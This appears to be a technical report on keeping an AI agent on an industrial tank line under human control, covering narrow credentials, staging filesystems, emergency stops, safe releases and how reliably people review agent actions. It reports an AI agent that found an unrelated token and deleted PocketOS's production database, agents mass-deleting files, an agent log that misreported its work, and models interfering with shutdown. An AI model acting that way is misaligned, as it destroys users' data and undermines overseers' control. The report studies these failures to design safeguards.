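On the tank line, a filter could block deletion commands aimed at the backup folder. It would miss a test script that overwrites the backup with an empty file. It would also block a monthly clean-up that removes old copies after newer ones have passed a trial restore.

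The 290 reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a mistake they reversed in a minute, so the unrecoverable share of all mistakes is probably below 40%. The harness may appear so often among the causes partly because most reports come from pages where users complain about the product.

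### Credentials and the PocketOS deletion

The system that receives a request checks the credential, so rewording the command does not change the result. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. The agent on the tank line could have a credential that lets it read plant data and create new backups, but not delete or overwrite old ones.

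In April 2026, a token with too much access let an agent delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane says that the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a deletion request.

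The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's software required no confirmation. Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so they appeared to be lost too. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could delete a volume. He says Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees that this token had maximum access. He says narrower tokens existed, including some for a single environment, but that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. He mentions detailed permissions only for third-party apps, so he doesn't contradict Crane's complaint that an ordinary token couldn't be limited to domains.

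Accounts also differ on what the agent was supposed to do. Crane did not specify the routine task, but a legal commentary on Mondaq says the agent had to resolve "a routine issue" in the trial environment. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says the developer gave the model access to production, whereas Crane says the agent found the token on its own initiative. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) adds that the volume had the same name in both environments, which may help explain the mistake. Crane also published the agent's "confession", but the model generated it after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

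Reports also conflict on how much data was recovered. Crane first wrote that three months of reservations were gone, and he spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Techzine also reports that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months. But Abdelwahab later wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Techzine's version closely follows Crane's first post, so it probably describes the situation before the recovery.

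A restorable copy had therefore existed all along, but Railway's interface showed the backups as unavailable. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible. The people who may need an emergency copy should know that it exists and how to get it.

The most direct way to stop the deletion would have been to limit the token's permissions. Railway would have refused the request if the token had covered only domains or only the trial environment. PocketOS had written safety rules into the agent's instructions, but they didn't stop it. A command filter would have had to recognise the deletion inside an ordinary web request. Railway's dashboard could collect proposed changes for review, but the agent's request didn't go through it.

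The storage layer could have made the deletion reversible. Deletions in Railway's dashboard took effect only after 48 hours, while the older interface that the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface and to the deletion of backups.

Narrow permissions would not enforce the whole backup rule on the tank line. An agent without deletion rights can't delete the last copy, but it also can't delete a fifth copy that nobody needs. The engineers could give the clean-up job a separate credential that the agent can't read. They would also have to search the agent's computer for forgotten tokens, because the agent effectively has the permissions of every credential it can find.

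### Checks on a planned change

Many teams describe their servers, networks and storage in text files and use a tool such as Terraform to make the real systems match. Before changing anything, the tool can produce a plan listing what it will create, alter or delete. With policy-as-code, engineers write their rules as code, and software checks every plan against them.

A rule to protect the tank line's backups could look like this in Rego, the language of the policy checker Open Policy Agent:

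```
deny contains message if {
    some item in input.resource_changes
    item.type == "backup_store"
    "delete" in item.change.actions
    message := sprintf("%s holds plant backups", [item.address])
}
```

The rule checks each planned change. If a change affects a backup store (an invented type for this example) and its actions include deletion, the rule adds a message to the list of refusals. The pipeline stops if that list contains anything. Terraform records a replacement as a deletion and a creation, so the rule also blocks a small edit that would make Terraform replace the store with an empty one.

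A plan shows the intended effect more directly than a command does, but it can omit consequences. If the backups are inside a larger volume, as they were at PocketOS, the plan may list only the deletion of that volume. The engineers need a second rule for anything that contains a backup store, and a third for edits that shorten the store's retention period. The tool must also carry out exactly the plan that passed the check. The check does not stop someone from deleting the store through the provider's website.

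The plan also doesn't show whether the files in the store would work on a controller. To check that, the rule needs another input, such as a record of the latest trial restore from a test system that the agent can't edit.

Developers can also remove dangerous operations from the tools an agent uses. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) reports that version 8 of the database software Prisma has no reset command and verifies every step of a migration (a scripted change to a database). The claim comes from the software's maker. An agent with the database password could still use a different tool.

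### Staging changes in the storage layer

The storage layer handles every change to a file, whichever command caused it, and can hold a change until someone has had time to review it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

Programmers often rely on version control to undo such damage, but a tool like Git records only selected files inside a project. People commonly exclude large files and files with passwords. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete along with the project's other files.

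Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS to address these problems. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS leaves the original alone and stores the new version separately. It shows the agent the altered files, so the agent can continue working as usual. The agent can't commit its own changes to the real files. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and either commits or discards them.

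YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the result looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. It can go back to a version it abandoned, because YoloFS keeps the whole history.

Once the agent has read a secret, discarding the agent's changes does not make the secret confidential again. For sensitive files, YoloFS therefore pauses the command and asks the user before allowing access. The user can answer once or set a lasting rule for that file or folder, and YoloFS refuses access if nobody answers in time. The rule applies to the file rather than the command, so the agent can't get around it by using a different program. Users can refine the rules as the agent works, so they don't have to predict everything it will need.

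Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For instance, a tool that was supposed to check code for errors also deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose source code the agent could not read.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 failed ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user about the other one. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the task, but they stayed staged, so the user could still reject them. Copilot also failed ten tasks without YoloFS, while Gemini failed nine and couldn't run the commands in the other two. Codex asked permission to run every command outside its sandbox, an isolated area with limited file access, but its requests did not show the commands' hidden effects.

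In one of the three accepted changes, a set-up script replaced a project's configuration with standard production values, and the agent judged them safe and expected. An agent could make the same mistake on the tank line if an installation script replaced the plant's setpoints with the manufacturer's defaults.

The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. Zhong and colleagues' speed test ended with a commit of more than 100,000 files. YoloFS needed only 3.5 extra seconds to commit them, but no one could review that many files properly. A team would also need automatic checks that run on the staged changes and list the most important files first.

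Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 98% without YoloFS and 99% with it, and the average number of times it needed the user fell from 0.9 per task to 0.4 with YoloFS. Codex completed 100% and also averaged 0.4, because it lets agents write freely within the project. YoloFS's advantage over Codex is therefore that users can undo those writes. A script approved every permission request, so the test measured interruptions, not whether people would refuse the right requests.

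Staging would help with the backup rule because, if the agent overwrote the only backup, the original would remain until an engineer committed the change. If she committed it without noticing, the original would be lost. Write-once storage adds protection against this by preventing anyone, even someone with a valid credential, from altering or deleting a file before a set date. It also preserves corrupted backups, so the plant still needs trial restores. Any delay before deletion also has to be long enough for someone to notice the loss. Railway's 48 hours would have been enough for PocketOS, whose systems failed at once, but a plant may not need its old setpoints for months.

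### Effects outside storage and hardware interlocks

Staging works only for effects that stay inside the system doing the staging. YoloFS could not have held back the PocketOS deletion, because the volume was on Railway's servers. It might have prompted the user before the agent read the token, depending on which folder contained the token file. An executive at Rubrik, which sells software for reversing agents' changes, says in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

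A setpoint edit in a staged file changes nothing in the plant until an engineer commits it and the pipeline loads it. But a tool call that opens an inlet valve takes effect at once, so a check on this kind of action has to come before the valve moves.

A hardware interlock can provide that check without relying on the controller program. On the tank line, engineers could wire a separate float switch into the pump's power circuit to cut power when the tank reaches a fixed level. Changing the setpoint or the software limit would not affect the switch. It also wouldn't depend on the existing level sensor, whose failure alone could cause an overflow in the fault tree. But a float can stick, and a wired limit cannot adjust for the product in the tank.

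Hardware can stop software from changing a backup, though it can't determine whether the backup is restorable. Staff could unplug a backup disk and lock it away, or use a disk with a write-protect switch. Many controllers also have a key switch that, in the "run" position, prevents anyone from loading a new program. An engineer could leave the switch in that position until a trial restore succeeds. These measures depend on people's habits. A disk in a cupboard goes out of date unless someone updates it, and staff who load programs every day may leave the key in the "program" position.

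### When strict permissions block legitimate work

Critics of strict permissions object that an agent can't do useful work if it has to ask for every file. Zhong and colleagues' study partly supports them. Forty-one reports involved sandboxes that either blocked legitimate work, such as running tests or building a project, or failed to protect the files inside them. Gemini completed only 75% of the routine tasks, mostly because its fixed policy refused access outside the project folder.

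Users who can't finish their work may also switch the protection off, so an overly strict rule can leave files less safe than a looser one they would have kept. One person disabled Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The agent on the tank line can have different restrictions for different actions. It could edit staged copies freely, because an engineer can discard them. It could read the files for its task without asking, but would need permission to open a file containing credentials. It would have no right to delete backups or operate the valve. If a job required more access, an engineer could grant it for one folder and a limited time.

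Delaying deletions and keeping staged copies also uses disk space. If the agent deletes old files because the disk is full, a 48-hour delay leaves the disk full, and the agent may delete more. The engineers would need spare capacity and a separate way to free space in an emergency. They could use an ordinary script, which a consultant recommended to IT Brew for critical tasks. The script would record what someone would need to restore the listed files, then remove only those files.

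## How human override is built in

Even with narrow permissions, the agent on the tank line may do something an engineer wants to prevent. The engineer can stop it, refuse its proposal, limit what it may do next, take over the work or reverse what it has done. People call all of these "override", but each needs its own equipment, and a system that offers one may lack the others. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, stopping the agent would not have helped, because only Railway could restore the data.

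### Stopping, approving, limiting, taking over and reversing

| Power | Example on the tank line | What the person must know | Time available | Who needs the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | An operator presses the button beside the pump | That something looks wrong | Often seconds | Anyone near the machine |
| Approve or refuse | An engineer decides on a new program | What will change, what the tests covered and what the line is doing | As long as the pipeline waits | The engineer responsible for the line |
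| Limit | A supervisor caps the inflow or withdraws the agent's right to load programs | Which actions are causing trouble | Minutes to hours | Whoever controls the limits and credentials |
| Take over | An operator fills the tank by hand | The level, the valve position and what the automation was doing | Until the process needs its next action | A trained operator |
| Reverse | An engineer reinstalls the previous program | Which version worked and what has changed since | Until the old copy or its usefulness is gone | Someone who may read backups and load programs |

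A stop should require the least knowledge and authority. The operator may see product on the floor without knowing why, and if she has to phone a manager first, the spill will continue during the call. A mistaken stop usually means some lost production, which a plant can tolerate, so everyone on the floor can have this power. Refusing a change requires more knowledge and authority, because the engineer has to understand the proposal and be able to say no while a production manager is waiting for it.

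Limits are useful when someone suspects a problem but can't yet tell how serious it is. A supervisor could let the agent keep editing and simulating but withdraw its permission to load programs. She could also cap the inflow at 2 litres a second, which would give the operator 39 seconds instead of three to react when a fill passes 850 litres.

When an operator takes over, the automation has to give up control. If she shuts the inlet valve while the agent still controls it, the agent may treat the closed valve as a fault and reopen it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses this by requiring a machine's selected control mode to override every other mode except the emergency stop. In a pipeline, switching to manual should likewise revoke the agent's permission to send commands.

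Reversal is the only one of these powers that works after the damage is done, and it gets harder with time. The engineer can easily reinstall the old program a day after replacing it, but after a month the plant may have recipes that only the new program can read.

### Emergency stops on machines

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop, in any operating mode, and the stop must override all other functions without impairing protections such as fire suppression. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and before that no start command may affect the operations it stopped.

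The previous edition, ISO (2006), required manual reset and introduced mechanical latching, which keeps the button pressed in. Without a latch, a machine might move again as soon as the operator lifted her hand, perhaps to reach in and clear a jam.

The operator resets the stop by releasing the latch, but this must not start the machine. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* quotes this rule from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, under which a reset only permits a restart. Someone must then give a separate start command. The two steps matter because the person at the button may not be able to see everyone near the machine.

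ISO also requires that nobody should have to consider the effects of the stop before pressing the button. The designers therefore have to decide in advance how quickly the machine slows down, in what order its parts shut down and which equipment stays on. A magnetic chuck, for instance, may need to keep holding a workpiece. On the tank line, the inlet valve must still close after the pump loses power, so the designers could fit a spring that shuts it.

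IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robots:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a machine may use categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but not category 2, because a category 2 stop leaves the drives powered and they could move again. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* says that a risk evaluation should determine the category and that a category 0 stop must have priority. These manufacturers are restating the standard for their customers, so an engineer designing a stop should work from the standard itself.

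A category 1 stop is sometimes safer than a category 0 stop. A heavy drum may coast for a minute after losing power, while a category 1 stop could use the motor to brake it in a few seconds.

Both ISO and the European Union's regulation treat the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards. The regulation doesn't require one on machines where it wouldn't reduce the risk, for example because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time.

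### Emergency stops in software

A pipeline can have the same features, although no standard among those above prescribes them for software.

| Feature | On a machine | In a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | The stop overrides every other command | The stop uses its own channel, which the agent can't block, and doesn't wait behind other jobs |
| Latching | The button stays pressed in | A "stopped" flag survives crashes and restarts, and the deployment tool checks it before every load |
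| Deliberate reset | A person releases the button | A named engineer clears the flag after checking the line |
| No restart on reset | A separate command starts the machine | Old jobs don't run when the flag clears |
| Category 0 | Power off at once | Revoke the agent's credentials and kill its process at once |
| Category 1 | Controlled halt, then power off | Accept no new jobs, finish or roll back the current transaction, then revoke the credentials |
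| Category 2 | Controlled halt, power on | Pause the agent and leave its session and credentials in place |

The latch that keeps the agent stopped has to be outside the agent's process. Many server platforms restart a program that ends unexpectedly, so an engineer might kill the agent and find it running again a few seconds later. If the agent saves notes on its progress, it may resume the same task. In some experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a stop should also work without the agent's cooperation.

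Revoking an agent's credential may not stop the agent immediately, because some servers accept a signed token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. An agent with a 15-minute token could still load a program 14 minutes after an engineer revokes the token. For a fast stop, the receiving system must check every request with the issuer, or someone must cut the agent's network connection. Neither measure recalls a request that the receiving system has already accepted, such as the rollouts in Gu and Zhu's model that finish by themselves.

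Queued jobs can cause the kind of automatic restart that machine designers try to prevent. Suppose a timer is due to load a program at 2:00 a.m. The engineer stops the pipeline at 1:50 and clears the flag at 2:10. If the scheduler runs missed jobs, it loads the program immediately, although nobody has asked it to start anything. The stop should therefore empty the queue or return each job to its approval point, where the engineer can check whether the job still makes sense.

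Designers also have to decide how much each button stops, which ISO calls its span of control. The button at the PLC stops the pump but doesn't prevent the deployment tool from loading a new program, and stopping the tool leaves the pump running. When machines work together, the European Union's regulation requires their stop controls to stop all related equipment that could be dangerous if left running. For an agent, related equipment could include the timers it has set, the jobs it has sent to other servers and any other agents it has started. The platform needs a list of these, because the agent may be unable to provide one after the stop.

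The stop should leave the logs, the level display and the tools for restoring backups running, because the engineer needs them to find out what happened and repair it. During the AWS outage, engineers had to repair internal tools before they could use them for the recovery.

### When stopping causes a forbidden state

Suppose an engineer halts the pipeline after the deployment tool has loaded the new setpoint table. The table sets the fill level for the foaming product at 850 litres, but the old program runs the pump at full flow up to the setpoint when it should slow the pump near the end. If an operator selects that product, the delays in reading the level and closing the valve could leave the tank with 910 litres plus foam.

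The line is in a forbidden state even before that fill starts, because nobody approved this combination of table and program. The stop caused the violation even though it worked as designed. Loading the program first wouldn't solve the problem, because the new program might then look up a pump speed that the old table doesn't contain.

An all-or-nothing release avoids both mixtures:

1. The deployment tool copies the new table and program into an unused part of the controller's memory while the old version continues to run.
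2. The controller checks that both files match the hashes the engineer approved.
3. With the pump off and the valve shut, the controller changes one stored number, which identifies the active version.
4. The old files stay in place until an engineer confirms that the new version works.

If someone stops the release during the first two steps, the line still has the old table and program. After the third step, it has both new files. The line never has one old file and one new one, provided that the controller writes the version number either completely or not at all. The remaining danger is a power cut during that write, so at start-up the controller should check the number and both hashes, and leave the pump off if they don't agree.

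This works because a single write switches both files. If the setpoint table is in a database on another server, the designer can use a two-phase commit. A coordinating program sends the database and the controller an instruction to prepare the change, and sends a second instruction to make it only after both confirm that they can. If someone stops the coordinator after both have confirmed but before it sends the second instruction, both systems have to wait because neither can determine whether to make the change.

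A version check is simpler. The engineers put the same release number in the table and the program, and the program starts a fill only if the numbers match. A stop can still leave mismatched files on the two systems, but the pump won't run with them. The old program needs this check too, so the engineers have to add it before the first release that depends on it.

If a controller doesn't have enough memory for two versions, the deployment tool must bring the line to its safe state, set a "release in progress" mark that survives a power cut, replace the files, and clear the mark once both hashes are correct. The pump must stay off while the mark is set. The program can't enforce this because it may be half overwritten, so the check belongs in a small part of the controller that releases never replace, or in a relay in the pump's power circuit.

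A lost connection during a load has the same effect as a stop at that moment. The European Union's regulation requires that a power or network failure not lead to a hazardous situation. In particular, the machine must not start unexpectedly, its parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way that could be hazardous, and the failure must not prevent it from stopping once someone has given the stop command. An all-or-nothing release helps prevent uncontrolled parameter changes, whatever interrupted the load.

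Designers can find such problems with Ramadge and Wonham's backward calculation by treating the stop as an uncontrollable event. The supervisor can't prevent a person from pressing the button, so a stop can happen in any state. A release step is safe only if halting everything right after it would not leave the system in a forbidden state. The two-step release fails this test because a stop right after the table loads would leave the system in such a state.

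The calculation assumes that the designers have already defined a safe state, which may not mean turning everything off. A tank of juice can stand for an hour with the pump off and the valve shut, but molten chocolate would set in the pipes, and a chemical reactor might overheat without its cooling pump. For the pipeline's data, a sensible safe state is the last complete version that an engineer approved. An operator can't work this out during a spill, and she may hesitate if she suspects that a stop might make things worse. ISO's rule that operators shouldn't have to consider the effects of a stop is meant to prevent that hesitation.

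### Choosing approval points

If the agent asked permission for every action, the engineer would have little time for other work. Designers therefore decide which actions need approval mainly by how much harm each could do and whether people could undo it. On the tank line, editing a staged copy needs no approval, but loading a program onto the PLC does. The agent shouldn't be able to delete the last backup even with approval, since a tired reviewer could approve the deletion by mistake and no one could undo it.

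A rough calculation can help with less obvious cases. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, d the probability that the reviewer notices, H the cost of the harm that remains after any repair, including the repair itself, and c the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile if

p × d × H > c

Suppose one proposed action in a hundred is wrong, the engineer who reviews them catches half of the errors, and each review costs €20 of her time. Requiring her approval then saves money if the average mistake costs more than €4,000. If the action can be reversed quickly, mistakes cost less and approval may be unnecessary. Plants rarely know these numbers well, and reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors when they have too many requests to answer. If an action could injure someone, the plant should not use this calculation to decide, and it needs an interlock as well as human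 approval.

Kersting and Benndorf ordered their PLC assistant's four levels by consequence, from advice that changes nothing to deployment on the controller. They contrast this with *Spec2Control*, which requests the engineer's input at steps where its confidence is low. Low confidence can reveal a difficult passage in the requirements, but it is a poor guide to danger because a model can have high confidence in a wrong setpoint and low confidence in the wording of a comment. A plant could use both methods and require approval for every deployment, regardless of the model's confidence.

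The example conversation that Kersting and Benndorf published also shows that an engineer may approve a change with little evidence that it works. The engineer asks for a change, compiles it successfully and deploys it without simulating it first. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that evaluating functional correctness would require tests with real hardware or an expert review. On the tank line, the engineers could add simulation as a separate level and make deployment available only after the simulation succeeds.

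General agent platforms offer similar controls. In LangChain, a framework for building agents, developers can specify which tool calls need a person's decision. When the agent makes such a call, the software pauses and lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject it. For the tank line, the developers could require approval for loading a program but not for running a simulation. A rule based only on the tool's name would treat a test controller and the production line alike, so the developers might give the agent a separate tool for each.

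Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform has an option called return of control, in which the agent hands the proposed action and its inputs back to the customer's application. A person can then change the inputs or add information before the action runs. Such edits are convenient but can undermine earlier checks. If an engineer changes a setpoint from 850 to 840 litres in the approval window, she creates a version nobody has tested. The pipeline should send it through the checks again instead of treating her edit as approval.

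### What a reviewer needs to see

For a decision on the tank line, the engineer should have at least the following information on one screen:

- the exact version, and its effect in plain terms, such as "product 14 will now fill to 850 litres and slow down near the end"
- the tests that ran, their results and the conditions that no test covered
- what the line is doing now, including whether the tank is filling
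- side effects, such as the loss of values stored on the controller
- how she can reverse the change and how long that will remain possible

The pipeline should generate these facts from the files, the tests and the PLC, because the agent's summary may omit important details. The agent can still explain the reason for the change. The engineer must also be able to open the full difference between the versions, since a plain-language description can hide an unrelated edit.

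If a fill starts or the agent submits a new version while she is reading, the pipeline should withdraw the request, update the screen and send a new one.

### When nobody answers

The engineer asked to approve a change may be asleep, on holiday or busy with another line. The pipeline can send the request to a second engineer, but if nobody answers, it should in most cases treat the silence as a refusal and continue with the approved version. The request should expire after a set time, because an approval given three days later may apply to a line that has since changed.

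An unanswered approval request is harder to handle when the current version is the dangerous one. If engineers discover that the running program ignores the interlock while a corrected version is waiting for approval, refusing the change would leave the fault in place, and loading it automatically would put an unreviewed program on the line. The pipeline should instead bring the line to its safe state until someone can decide. The default for unanswered requests therefore has to specify what the plant does, as well as what happens to the request.

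The European Union's regulation has a related rule that remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. A pipeline could use the same method during a long task. The agent's permission to change anything would expire after ten minutes unless an engineer renewed it. If she left her desk, the agent would lose that permission even if nobody noticed a problem. The method would not help if she renewed the permission out of habit.

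### Systems that learn from interruptions

Some controllers keep learning while they run, so stopping them may affect their later behaviour. In reinforcement learning, software receives a numerical reward for its results and gradually learns to choose actions that increase that reward. If being stopped reduces its reward, it may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and brings it indoors. The lost reward may teach the robot to stay inside even on dry days. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learning method that such interruptions would not distort.

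In their definition, someone may interrupt the system at chosen moments by replacing the action it selected with another. An attempted interruption at time t succeeds with probability θₜ. The system is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and what to do instead, some sequence of θₜ approaching 1 still lets it learn to act as it should in a world without interruptions. Such a system does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

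Two common learning methods differ in this respect. Both estimate the value Q of taking an action a in a state s, from the reward r and the value of the next state s′. The constant γ sets how much future rewards count:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that actually followed

Suppose a learning pump controller earns 6 points for filling a tank slowly or 10 for filling it fast. The operator interrupts half of the fast fills when the tank is nearly full, and those earn nothing. With γ = 1, Q-learning assigns the nearly full tank a value of 10, because finishing the fill is the best action there. Sarsa includes the forced stops and averages 5, so a controller using Sarsa switches to slow fills. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under their conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible without modification and a modified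 form of Sarsa is too.

A drawback is that the interruptions do not change the Q-learning controller's preference for fast fills, even if the operator stopped them because they were dangerous. The designers have to address the danger separately, by penalizing dangerous filling or limiting the flow. A system that is indifferent to being stopped also has no incentive to keep the stop button working, and might disable it by accident.

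The proof also describes behaviour after unlimited learning, so it gives no guarantee for the first week. The definition lets some interruptions fail while θₜ rises towards 1, because the system must continue to explore. Orseau and Armstrong's result is about what a system learns from interruptions, and a plant still needs a physical emergency stop that works every time.

The agent on the tank line is a language model, and such models usually don't update their internal values during a task. Interruptions could still influence it if it saved notes such as "loads succeed more often at night", or if its developer later trained it on logs in which stopped tasks counted as failures. The theorem doesn't cover either case, but engineers can review the notes, and developers can mark interrupted tasks so that training doesn't penalise them.

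### Legal requirements and official guidance

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, decide not to use it, and interpret, disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. A command that kills an agent but leaves a release half-installed on a controller would probably not meet that last requirement. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

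None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I.

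Under the same amendment, Article 14 will not apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The regulation's rules on stopping will apply earlier, from 20 January 2027, when the regulation replaces the current directive. They will cover new machines with or without AI.

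It is unclear whether these requirements would cover the agent on the tank line. The European Union now defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, AI used only for purposes such as automation, convenience or quality control doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that adjusts the interlock while the line runs would probably count. One that drafts programs in an office may not be a component of the machine, even though its mistakes could end up in the machine's programs. A company using either kind of agent would need legal advice about its own system.

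In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the use of AI in the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. It advises operators to keep people involved in important decisions, plan for the AI's failure, and include the AI in their existing safety and incident procedures. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions in these environments. The guidance isn't binding, but a plant can follow it now, while the European rules for AI in machinery are still unwritten.

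## How reliably people notice and stop a dangerous action

Suppose the agent on the tank line asks an engineer to approve a program that raises the interlock's limit to 1,000 litres. Requiring her approval protects the tank only if she notices the new limit, understands that the tank could now overflow, has time to work this out and is willing to refuse. If any of these conditions is not met, she approves the program and the pipeline loads it.

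If she managed each of the four steps 80% of the time, given that she had managed the ones before it, she would stop only about 41% of dangerous changes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% is invented, but researchers have measured some of these steps, mostly with people who supervise programming agents, and one large test measured all of them together.

### Seeing the request and understanding its effect

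Many people don't read what they approve. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests, a pattern known as approval fatigue. These answers are self-reported, so the actual share who read carefully is probably lower.

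People who check an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 105 carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

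The survey also included 65 developers whose systems, like the tank line, could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed. For six of seven kinds of action, these developers reported approving without close review more often than the other respondents did. The respondents were volunteers, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspected bots and hurried answers, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

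In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at an agent's requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This extra attention to risky requests helps only if people can recognize them, and the text of a command often doesn't show the risk. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes temporary build files in one project and the source code in another.

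An agent's own account of its actions can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study in which one participant was ordering food through a web-browsing agent. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

Finished work is also hard to judge. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each work on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five.

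People who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. Skill in the programming language helped, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57.1% of the defects and the six beginners 16.7%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an engineer who has used the agent for a year may be no better at checking it than a new user.

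People notice some problems that automated tests miss. *When Errors Become Narratives*, an earlier study summarised in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), examined 22 incidents in one production system. People looking at the results discovered about 70% of the incidents, while tests discovered almost none. But the incidents had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Checking results this way helps an engineer decide to restore an old program, but it happens too late to stop her from loading the new one.

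### Time and the willingness to refuse

An approval point waits as long as the engineer needs, but she has other work and a deadline. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study said that with three hours left to deliver, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

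More time might not help as much as this suggests. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed medicines using software that sometimes gave wrong advice. Interrupting them did not significantly change how often they followed the wrong advice or overlooked a problem the software had failed to flag.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment in which participants had few requests to review and could read each one in plain language. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

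The first group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information).

| Who decided | People | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked | Time spent deciding |
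|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

In the second group, the model correctly referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

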